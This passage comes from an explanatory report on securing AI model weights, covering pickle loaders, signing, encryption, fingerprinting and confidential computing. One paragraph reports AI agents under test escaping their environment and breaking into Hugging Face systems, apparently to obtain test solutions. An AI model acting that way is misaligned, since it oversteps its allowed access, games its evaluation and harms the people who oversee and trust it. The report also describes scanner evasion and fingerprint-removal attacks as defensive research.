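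Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most common software for building models, has by default used a restricted loader that runs only functions on a short approved list. But Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would block. Some libraries turn off the restricted loader so that their own models will load. One is flair, a text-processing library with a model that has been downloaded more than a million times.

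Users of such models have to fall back on scanners, which search a file for functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One used functions missing from the scanners' lists, and the other called a listed function indirectly. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marked the flair model as suspicious, but the researchers read its instructions and found it harmless.

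PickleBall, a security tool, reads the source code of the library that made a model, identifies the functions a harmless model from that library would need, and blocks all others. In its developers' tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models but also rejected about a fifth of 252 harmless ones. A user who can choose the safetensors version of a model doesn't need such a tool to load the weights safely.

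### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Even users who choose the right repository and a safe format depend on the hub to send them the file that the developer uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the test's solutions. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

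In its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. A longer account followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its finding that the intruder had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and had read some technical records of searches. OpenAI published its own report in August. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments weeks before the intrusion.

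Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about the software it distributes, which it said it had "verified clean". This difference is reasonable because a company can rebuild or inspect its own software, but it would be much harder to confirm that each of 2 million models is still what its owner uploaded. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder had gained permission to make changes, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped, and that the findings cover only the logs and machines the company examined.

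Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the credentials and tokens affected by the intrusion, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone downloaded an altered model, but users had to rely on the hub's assurance. Many download sites display a file's hash beside it, which lets users detect accidental damage. An intruder who controls the site can probably replace the hash along with the file, so users need a check that does not depend on the hub.

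### Signing a model, step by step

Developers can provide such a check by signing their models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes it as a signature format that covers the hash of each file in a model's folder. The format builds on Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore uses short-lived keys tied to a login, so developers don't have to guard a signing key for years.

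Suppose that Alice decides to publish her 1-terabyte model openly, as 200 files of 5 gigabytes each plus a few small ones.

1. Her computer hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. Alice logs in with an account that people know to be hers, such as her work email. Sigstore gives her a certificate that links this account to a new signing key, which soon expires.
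4. Her computer signs the manifest and throws the key away.
5. Sigstore adds the signature to Rekor, a public log that anyone can search.
6. Alice uploads the model together with the signed manifest, the certificate and proof of the log entry.

When Bob downloads the model, his computer hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It then verifies the signature and confirms that Alice signed while her key was valid. If a single byte of one file has changed, that file's hash will not match, and Bob only has to download that 5-gigabyte file again. This check works even if the hub is dishonest, because the hub never held Alice's key.

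The log also protects Alice. A thief who takes over her email account can sign a model in her name, but the signature will appear in the log, where she can find it if she checks. Under the OpenSSF specification, companies can instead sign with long-lived keys they manage themselves.

Bob still has to know which account should have signed the model. The criminals behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed their files correctly with their own account. A program that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted the files, so it also has to check that the account on the certificate is the one OpenAI is known to use.

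### How many developers sign

NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign the models in its catalogue, NGC. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* notes that checking those signatures at download is still a manual step that users can easily skip. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, ships a tool that automatically checks a model before it starts on a company's servers, but only if an administrator has marked the model for checking.

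There seems to be no published count of how many models on public hubs have signatures, but the available descriptions suggest that complete signing is uncommon. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and rarely sign a whole release on open hubs.

Checking also takes time. A computer that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs more than eight minutes to check 1 terabyte, which is a nuisance for a company that starts new servers whenever demand rises. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running the checks on graphics chips, and *Sentry* (2025) aims to check models as they load.

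### Unaltered is not the same as safe

If developers sign only the weights, attackers can change the other files in the release. For example, a chat template is a small text file that arranges the user's message and the developer's instructions into the model's input format. An attacker could edit the template to add instructions that the user never sees, and the weights would still match their signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack through such files and reports that signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would prevent it.

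Even if every file is signed, the signatures only show that the files haven't changed since they were signed. If Alice signs a pickle file that contains malicious code, the file will pass Bob's check and the code will still run when he loads it. A signature on the model also doesn't cover the data Alice trained it on, or the drivers and libraries Bob runs it with. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* lists these among the gaps in current practice. Fine-tuning Alice's model changes the weights, so the new version needs its own signature.

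The most common gap may come from quantisation. People who run models on their own computers mostly use copies with rounded weights, often in a format called GGUF. The person who makes such a copy is usually not the developer who signed the original. The copy's maker can sign it, but that signature only shows who published the copy, not whether it is faithful to the developer's model.

A user can check whether a converted file is genuine by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files bit for bit. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded how the conversion software had been built, which is needed to repeat the conversion exactly, although the original weights and other input data were available for up to 148 of them.

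Processors round numbers differently. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. If it rounds the product to 1.51 before subtracting, it gets 0. If it rounds only after subtracting, it gets 0.0029. Much smaller differences of this kind can change which rounded value the conversion software chooses for a weight. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model on different processors and get different files, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

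Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by the same publisher. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one. When they added the build setting that controls rounding and the list of how precisely to store each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly on ordinary PC processors. They never found the right settings for the eighth, which came from an older version of the software. They also had to use the publisher's calibration data, a file the software uses to determine which weights matter most. When they recalculated this data for one model from the same text, small differences in the result changed 141 of the 335 tables of weights.

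Accepting a converted file that is only close to the expected result is not safe. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for the normal differences between honest conversions, and that a targeted change could escape their statistical test. They recommend that whoever converts a model sign a list of all the inputs and settings so that anyone can repeat the conversion. They also tested a compiler setting that made the converted files identical on the two types of processor they tried, with no measurable loss of quality. That setting is not the default in llama.cpp, the most widely used conversion software. Even an exact match does not rule out malicious weights, because a developer can design weights that behave well at full precision but badly once rounded, and an honest conversion would reproduce that flaw.

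## How can weights be delivered to approved users only, and what stops those users from passing them on?

Meta sent LLaMA to approved researchers as unencrypted files, so anyone with a copy could run it. A developer can instead encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved users. Several companies and researchers have built this method into file formats. Encryption keeps people without the key from using the weights, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing them after decrypting them. Other researchers therefore try to make copies traceable, so that an owner can find out who leaked one and hold them responsible.

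### One encrypted file, from packing to loading

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to safetensors, the file format that runs no code. It encrypts only the tables of weights, or tensors, and leaves the file's header readable, so a program can still find and load one tensor without decrypting the rest. But the header lists the name and dimensions of every tensor, so anyone who downloads the file can learn a lot about the model's architecture.

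Suppose Alice packs her model in this format and puts it on a public hub.

1. Her computer picks a random key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with it. The largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, with 32 billion parameters, had 707 tensors and so needed 707 keys.
2. It wraps all these keys under a single master key and writes the wrapped keys into the header.
3. Alice adds her access rules to the header, along with the address of a key broker. This is a server that holds the master key and releases it only to requesters who meet her rules.
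4. Her computer signs the header, so that nobody can change the rules or the wrapped keys unnoticed.

Bob downloads the file and opens it with a compatible loading program.

1. The program fetches the public signing key and checks the signature on the header.
2. It checks Alice's local rules, which might limit the model to certain devices.
3. It sends the header to the key broker, together with information about Bob's machine.
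4. The broker checks the signature again, so Bob can't submit a header with looser rules. It then applies Alice's remote rules and, if Bob passes, sends him the master key.
5. Bob's program unwraps the tensor keys and decrypts each tensor the first time it needs it.

The header also contains the address of the signing key, so Bob's program has to check that the key belongs to Alice, as with signed models on public hubs. Alice writes her rules in Rego, an existing language for access policies. Her strictest option is to require the hardware to confirm which software it is running.

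Alice can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random tenth of them made saving an 8-billion-parameter model only about 5% slower. This option suits a company that has retrained part of a public model, since the other weights are public anyway. It is riskier for a closed model, because a thief could read most of the weights and might be able to retrain the rest.

### What the encryption costs

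Zhu and colleagues measured the overhead on six versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows their results for the largest version, whose weights take up about 64 GB. Transformers and vLLM are widely used programs for running models.

| 32-billion-parameter model | Ordinary file | Encrypted file |
|---|---|---|
| Time to save | 77 seconds | 150 seconds |
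| Time to load in Transformers | 21 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Time to load in vLLM | 8 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Speed in vLLM once loaded | 43.1 tokens a second | 42.9 tokens a second |

The encrypted file was only 178 kilobytes larger than the unencrypted one. The main drawback is slower startup, as vLLM took between 6 and 20 times as long to load the encrypted version across the six models. The paper reports an average of about 8 times, but its individual measurements average about 13 times.

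Decryption accounts for only a small part of that wait. In the researchers' test, a tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds to load, including less than 0.06 seconds for decryption. The program spent most of the rest copying data between parts of memory, so better software could probably remove much of the delay. For now, the delay matters more to companies that often start new servers than to those that load a model once and run it for weeks.

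### What the encryption leaves out

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete file and can inspect it, copy it and try to reverse-engineer it with any available tool, but does not have the decryption keys. They also assume that a trustworthy key broker exists, and treat protecting the broker and delivering keys as out of scope.

Someone who steals an approved user's login may be able to request the decryption key from the broker that issues it, and someone who breaks into the broker may get the master keys to every model it serves. A key is also much easier to smuggle out than the model, because bandwidth limits that could delay the theft of a terabyte for months are useless against 32 bytes, which fit in a text message. If the encrypted file is on a public hub, one leaked key opens every downloaded copy.

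Bob himself is harder still to guard against. The local rules run on his own machine, where he can change the loading program to ignore them. He can't bypass the remote rules this way, but once he meets them he receives the master key, and his computer decrypts the weights into memory. He can then save them as an ordinary safetensors file and give it to anyone.

Other encrypted formats have the same limit. Zhu and colleagues describe Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, as a format for loading encrypted models quickly from cloud storage, with only limited tools for managing keys. Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can also run encrypted models, but only in certain formats and with the companies' own software. These descriptions come from the developers of a competing format, so they may be somewhat unfair. The formats compete on speed and convenience, but in every case an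 ordinary processor needs the decrypted weights, so someone with full control of the machine can copy them.

This also limits revocation. If Alice removes Bob from the broker's list, he can't open later versions that she encrypts under a new key. He also can't load the current version after his server restarts, unless he has saved the master key or the weights. Requiring his program to contact the broker every day would not help, because he could run saved weights with a different program.

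Revocation therefore works on honest customers whose licence has expired, but much less well on dishonest ones. It is more useful to a developer who often releases better models, because a former customer's copy soon becomes outdated.

Approved users sometimes leak weights. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), it was a private model that its developer, Mistral, had shared with early-access users. Encrypting the file would have protected it from outsiders in transit, but would not have stopped an early-access user from posting it.

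### Planting a fingerprint

If Alice can't stop Bob from copying her model, she may be able to prove that a copy came from him. Before sending him the weights, she trains his copy to give particular answers to a set of secret questions. Each question and its answer form a fingerprint. If she later suspects that a website is running Bob's copy, she can send the site the questions as an ordinary customer, without seeing its weights.

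A good secret question looks ordinary, and its answer is sensible but unusual. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) use the model itself to choose the answers. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. They rank the tokens by probability, exclude the top ones that together account for 80% of the total, and pick one of the next three at random. For example, if the question asks for a good pet for a small flat, the model might normally suggest a cat or a fish, and the planted answer might be "gecko".

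Because only the owner knows which of the three tokens was picked, a model without the fingerprint has at most a 1 in 3 chance of giving the same answer. The chance of it matching ten such answers in a row is at most 1 in 59,049. But a real copy may have lost some of its fingerprints, so an owner also needs a rule for partial matches. Suppose she asks M questions, chose each answer from k candidates, and accuses a host if more than m answers match. The researchers show that the chance of accusing an innocent host is at most

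exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²).

With 100 questions and three candidates for each, an innocent model should match about 33 answers at most. If Alice accuses someone only when more than 60 match, her risk of making a false accusation is below 1 in a million, according to the formula.

The owner also has to convince other people that the model is hers. A dishonest owner could ask a rival's model odd questions, write down the answers, and claim to have planted them. Chain & Hash, a 2024 fingerprinting scheme, makes such false claims harder by using a cryptographic calculation to pick the answers.

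Proving that a hosted model matches a fingerprint usually reveals the question used to test it, and the host can then block that question. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore assume that each fingerprint may work only once, which is one reason they want to plant thousands of them in a model.

Fingerprints also increase the storage or computing needed for distribution. If every customer's copy has different fingerprints, every copy has different weights, so Alice can no longer store one encrypted file for all of them. She has to store a separate file for each customer or make each copy when a customer asks for it.

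### Watermarks and natural fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that the owner can detect. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into green and red at each step, and the model slightly favours green. Readers don't notice the pattern, but the owner can use the rule to count the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 green ones. The chance of such text containing 150 or more is less than one in a trillion.

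Watermarks were designed to show that a model wrote a certain text. To trace the model itself, an owner can train it to put the watermark in its answers about a chosen subject, such as health.

Researchers can also look for peculiarities that a model already has, and some reserve the word "fingerprint" for these. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes how to search for small changes to a question that make the protected model switch to an otherwise unlikely answer. A copy of the model should make the same switch, while an unrelated model should not.

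Tests for such peculiarities have already exposed one undeclared copy. Nasery, Contente and colleagues report that in 2024 public testing linked Llama3-V, from a team at Stanford, to the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the team had not credited. The team withdrew its model. A natural fingerprint doesn't require the owner to change the weights, but it is the same in every copy, so it can show that a leaked model is Alice's but not that Bob leaked it.

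### Sentient's plan to charge for every use

Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with blockchains, wants to let people run a model on their own machines while its owner still earns money from every use. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines this goal as a model that is open (anyone can download it and run it locally), monetisable (the owner can charge for each use) and loyal (it gives good answers only when the owner has approved the use in advance).

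In the formal version, a user's computer turns a question into a short code and sends the code to the owner. If the owner approves, the user gets back a permission token that works only for that question, and runs the model on both. The answer must be nearly as good as the original model's with a valid token and clearly worse without one, and the extra step must add little to the running time. But if the code hides the question, the owner can charge for it without being able to judge whether it is dangerous.

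If a model is protected only by a check in front of it that blocks questions without a valid token, someone who has the file can find the check and delete it. The check would have to be built into the model's calculations so deeply that removing it ruined the model, and no practical method does this for large models in ordinary software. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no scheme can be perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers, because such an attacker can always learn to imitate the model.

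Sentient's version, OML 1.0, drops the requirement for approval in advance and relies instead on fingerprints and a financial penalty. Cheng (2025) describes it as "without Loyalty" in conference slides also titled *OML*. The project's white paper, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, explains what would happen if Bob's company wanted to offer Alice's model to the public.

1. Bob accepts a licence and locks up a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out or confiscates money by fixed rules.
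2. He receives a copy of the model with fingerprints that no other customer's copy has.
3. Whenever one of his customers asks a question, Bob's company reports it, pays a fee and receives a signed permission. It can send these reports in batches.
4. Inspectors pose as customers and ask Bob's service the secret questions.
5. If the service gives a planted answer and Bob has no permission on record for that question, the contract confiscates some or all of his deposit and gives the inspector a share.

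Bob also loses money if another company is found running his copy without paying. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because the system detects violations only after they happen.

The blockchain holds the deposits, records payments and who owns each model, and settles disputes by rules that everyone can read, so Alice and Bob don't have to trust each other or an intermediary company with the money. But it doesn't hide the weights. The machines that plant the fingerprints need the original model, and the white paper acknowledges that these machines must usually be fully trusted. It expects the model's developers to run them in most cases.

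The inspections can be very effective as long as the fingerprints work. If Bob pays for 90% of questions and inspectors ask 50 secret ones, his chance of escaping detection is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a system with 1,024 working fingerprints would almost certainly catch a host who paid for less than 98.6% of questions.

### How many fingerprints a model can hold

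Cheng and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprints in Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the loss of accuracy small by repeatedly averaging the changed weights with the original ones during training. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, several of whom also work on OML, later planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark score.

However, measures that preserve the model's quality also make the fingerprints easier to lose. With 1,024 fingerprints and these measures, Llama scored 61.1 on a set of standard tests and kept 77% of its fingerprints after further training. Without the measures, it scored 58.0 and kept 97%.

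Companies usually put their own instructions before a customer's question, which can also disrupt a fingerprint. When Cheng and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, only 62% of the fingerprints worked. Using sample instructions when planting the fingerprints raised this to 99% but lowered the model's accuracy score from 0.55 to 0.46. With a gentler version of this method, 94% of the fingerprints worked and the accuracy score was 0.50. For the version of Mistral-7B already trained to follow instructions, the share of fingerprints that worked rose from 47% to 98% with no loss of accuracy.

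### Surviving ordinary changes

Many customers have good reasons to fine-tune a model on their own documents, round its weights to save memory, or merge it with another model by combining their weights. Any of these changes can accidentally damage a fingerprint. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on 50,000 examples erased few fingerprints when the model had few to begin with, but most of them when it had thousands.

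| Fingerprints planted | Left after fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues did much better with their method of choosing answers, keeping over 60% of 8,192 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B.

Other teams' results conflict on an older scheme called Instructional Fingerprinting. *DNF* (2026) reports that the scheme kept all its fingerprints after fine-tuning and was robust to merging, but *KinGuard* (2026) reports that it was unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly lost its fingerprints in merging. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and merged different models, which may explain the disagreement. Both papers report that fine-tuning completely erased the fingerprints of Chain & Hash.

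Newer schemes look better in their own developers' tests, though each seems to have a different weakness. KinGuard's fingerprints survived merging almost intact. Those in *ForgetMark* (2026) also resisted merging but faded as fine-tuning went on. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived rounding and, in most models, ordinary fine-tuning. An owner can't rely on these results for a different model, since she doesn't know what a customer will do to it. She would have to plant more fingerprints than she needs and expect to lose some.

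### Surviving deliberate removal

A host who wants to cheat will choose changes that damage the fingerprints most and the model least. Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten schemes against a host who has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but not the secret questions. In their main results, the host escaped every check under eight of the schemes, 94% of checks under a ninth, and 65% under the tenth. The model usually lost less than 10% of its performance, and often less than 5%.

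The eight schemes that failed completely include the one that Nasery, Hayase and colleagues developed for Sentient. Four of the five people who developed the attacks also worked on OML, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Another team's *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an attack that made planted answers fail completely.

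These results undermine the calculation of Bob's chance of escaping. The 98.6% figure assumes that the 1,024 fingerprints work and that Bob can't avoid them. If he can suppress them all, inspectors won't catch him however many secret questions they ask.

The scheme that held up best was a watermark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which introduced the scheme, reports that it passed every test, including some against active opponents. Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked an earlier version and still detected the watermark in about 35% of answers. That could be enough for an owner who asks several questions. The test wrongly detects the watermark in about 1% of answers from an unrelated model, so in 20 answers the owner would expect 7 detections from a stolen model and 0.2 from an unrelated one. But a host who worked out which subject triggers the watermark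 could refuse to answer questions on that subject.

Customers can also compare their copies, and the questions on which Bob's and Carol's models disagree may reveal the fingerprints. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random selection of customers, so that any small group is likely to share some that its members can't find by comparison. In a simulation where three of 2,048 customers cooperated, the method almost always identified at least one of the three when there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, with about 500 in each copy. By their formula, guaranteeing this with five cooperating customers requires about 770 times as many fingerprints as with three. They think large groups are unlikely, because a group has to run every member's model for each question.

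Researchers have since looked for marks that don't depend on memorised answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to structure its answers on a certain subject in a particular way, which the owner can detect by asking ordinary questions. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and Zhang (2026) compare how two models transform information from layer to layer. They report that this natural fingerprint survives fine-tuning, merging and attacks designed to defeat it. The method depends on a model's internal calculations, so it suits leaked files better than services that return only answers. It also can't identify which customer leaked the file.

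### Does catching a leak count as access control?

OML 1.0 gives the host all the weights and relies on the host having more to lose by cheating than it can gain. This is closer to enforcing a contract than to normal access control, which decides who can use something before they use it. Cheng acknowledges that the owner can't take back access once a host has the model. The system also doesn't detect private use, because inspectors can query only services they can access.

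The scheme could still help enforce a contract. Many hosts are established companies that need to advertise to find customers, so inspectors can find them and they can be sued. However, the deposit has to be large. If a host can make $10 million by not reporting its use, and has a 50% chance of being caught, a deposit below $20 million won't deter it on financial grounds alone. Few small companies could afford that, and they would also risk losing it if their copy were stolen by a hacker, who has no deposit at stake.

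A developer who mainly wants to be paid can tolerate some cheating and might accept these odds once fingerprints are harder to remove. Penalizing users afterwards does little for a developer who worries about the harm people could do with the model. Cheng's slides make the same point about high-risk uses, where "harm cannot be monetized" and even one harmful answer may be too many.

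## Can hardware keep weights secret from the person who owns the machine?

Fingerprints and deposits only let Alice penalise Bob after he has copied her weights. He can copy them because his computer decrypts them into memory he controls. Confidential computing is designed to remove that control. Bob's processor decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hides its memory from him and his operating system and outputs only the model's answers.

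The processor computes with the unencrypted weights, but it encrypts them whenever it sends them to the memory modules on the circuit board, using a key that never leaves the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as extending encryption to data in use.

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six of them. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine can run existing software with few changes, which suits the large programs that run language models. But a flaw in any of that software could expose the weights, so Alice has to trust more code.

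### From an encrypted file to an answer

Suppose Bob wants to run Alice's 1-terabyte model on a server in his own building, and Alice doesn't want him to have the weights.

1. Bob's server starts a protected virtual machine containing software that Alice has approved. The CPU picks a new key for this virtual machine and encrypts its memory.
2. The CPU hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
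3. Alice's key broker sends a random number. The CPU signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. The graphics chip (GPU) signs a statement about itself with a private key that NVIDIA built into it at the factory. These signed statements are the attestation.
4. The broker checks the attestation. If it passes, the broker wraps the model key under the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
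5. The virtual machine unwraps the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
6. Users send encrypted questions and get answers back. When the virtual machine shuts down, the chips destroy their keys.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the fourth step. The signature has to trace back to the chip's manufacturer, which shows the chip is genuine. The measurement has to match the approved software. If Bob adds one line that saves the weights to his disk, the hash changes and the broker refuses. The random number has to be the one the broker just sent, or Bob could replay an attestation he recorded before changing the software. The signed statement also has to include the virtual machine's public key, or Bob could forward a genuine attestation and collect the model key himself.

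NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same order of events. The virtual machine receives secrets such as a model key only after the company's attestation service compares the CPU's and GPU's reports with a list of known-good values. This normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

This gives Alice much more control than an encrypted file alone. Bob never holds the model key or the decrypted weights, so if she tells the broker to refuse him, he can't load the model again after a restart. She can also write the approved software so that it stops after, say, 100,000 answers unless the broker renews its permission. If Bob deletes that rule, the software's measurement changes and the broker won't release the key.

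### Who Alice still has to trust

Alice no longer has to trust Bob, but she now depends on several companies and a good deal of software.

| What Alice relies on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The CPU maker, Intel or AMD | A design flaw exposes protected memory, or a thief takes the company's signing keys and vouches for fake chips |
| The GPU maker, NVIDIA | The same, for the GPU |
| Firmware, the built-in software that starts the chips and enforces the isolation | A bug lets the machine's owner switch off the protection |
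| The attestation service | An error in its list of known-good versions lets a vulnerable machine pass |
| The key broker | An intruder takes the model keys from it directly |
| The approved software | A bug or a forgotten debugging tool sends the weights out while the attestation remains valid |

Alice has the most influence over the last of these, and it is easy to underestimate. An attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. Forough and colleagues note that the evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it. If Alice approves a version with a security flaw, the hardware will correctly report that Bob is running that version.

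The approved software also has to answer questions, so a customer can still distil the model from its answers. The machine's owner can also switch it off at any time. NVIDIA's white paper on the system, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), treats attacks that only stop the machine from working as out of scope.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

A CPU is far too slow to run a large model for many users, so the weights also have to be safe on the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection needs a CPU that can run a protected virtual machine.

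The GPU cannot read that virtual machine's memory directly, so a program inside the virtual machine encrypts each batch of weights and puts it in the bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that anyone on the machine can read. The GPU fetches the batch and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Both sides authenticate and count the messages, so decryption fails if an attacker alters a message or resends an old one. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection directly and skip the bounce buffer if the CPU also supports this.

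The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. In protected mode, it also closes the debugging and remote-management routes that could reach a customer's data. It turns off its performance counters too, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing.

When a model is too large for one GPU, the traffic between GPUs also needs protection. A B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, has about 183 GB of usable memory, so Alice's 1-terabyte model needs at least six of them, and they constantly exchange intermediate results. The previous generation, Hopper, sends this traffic unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Eight B200s together have nearly 1.5 terabytes of memory, which is enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each but not at two. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in 2026, encrypts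 every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Independent researchers have found gaps in the GPU protection, though not in its core. The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that NVIDIA's system secures bulk data but not always related metadata. For example, the system encrypts the contents of the commands the CPU sends to the GPU, but not the records describing the queue that holds them. The researchers also found that NVIDIA's proprietary components make the system hard for outsiders to analyse.

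In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues raise a more basic objection. On Blackwell, both the isolation of the GPU's memory and the checking of its code depend on the CPU's TEE, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection also defeats the GPU's. They want AI chips that can block access from the rest of the server on their own, even when an attacker fully controls it.

Thiergart and colleagues also criticise commercial designs for not covering physical attacks. A chip has to hold unencrypted weights while it calculates, so the draft requires tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory. This protection might wipe the data when it detects an attack. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows how to avoid having to trust the CPU. But Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

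### What the protection costs

Running a large model under this protection now slows it by a few per cent if the operator sets it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200s and Intel's TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in low figures, but they also report unfavourable ones.

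| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, updated software | About 1% |
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, the same model | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large slowdowns come from how ordinary software uses the GPU. Each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In a test with the serving program vLLM, each step of producing text involved about 185 commands. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and speed fell from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this delay. The protection also forces the GPU to wait while each new token travels back to the CPU, but an update to the serving software removes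 that wait.

Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove, but an operator can reduce it by using fewer links. On four GPUs, the 229-billion-parameter model ran at 94% of its eight-GPU speed and lost half as much speed to encryption.

The loss also depends on how the operator divides a model. When Asad and Grunseid split layers of one model across GPUs, the loss grew from 9% for inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. When they divided another model so that the GPUs exchanged less data, it shrank from 11% to 2%. Both tests used short answers of 256 tokens, which make the loss look high. When a model read 32,000 tokens and wrote about 2,000, they could not measure any loss.

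Weights also load more slowly. The connection from CPU to GPU carried 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6, so filling one GPU with 150 GB of weights would take about 43 seconds instead of 3. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or how much it delays startup.

NVIDIA tested newer B300 GPUs with a 397-billion-parameter model and got similar results. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance, though its own table shows losses of 1% to 7.5%. At a 3% loss, a company needs about 103 servers to do the work of 100. That is a small expense for protecting a model that cost $100 million to train, so speed is no longer a strong argument against using TEEs to serve one. The case against TEEs is stronger for training, because a loss of 10–13% would add about $11 million to $15 million to a $100 million training run, and companies already control their training clusters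 tightly.

### Hiding prompts from the host, or weights from the customer

Many organisations already use confidential computing, mostly for things other than weights. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, in which 18% of more than 600 IT leaders had it in production and another 57% were testing it. Those figures cover all kinds of sensitive data.

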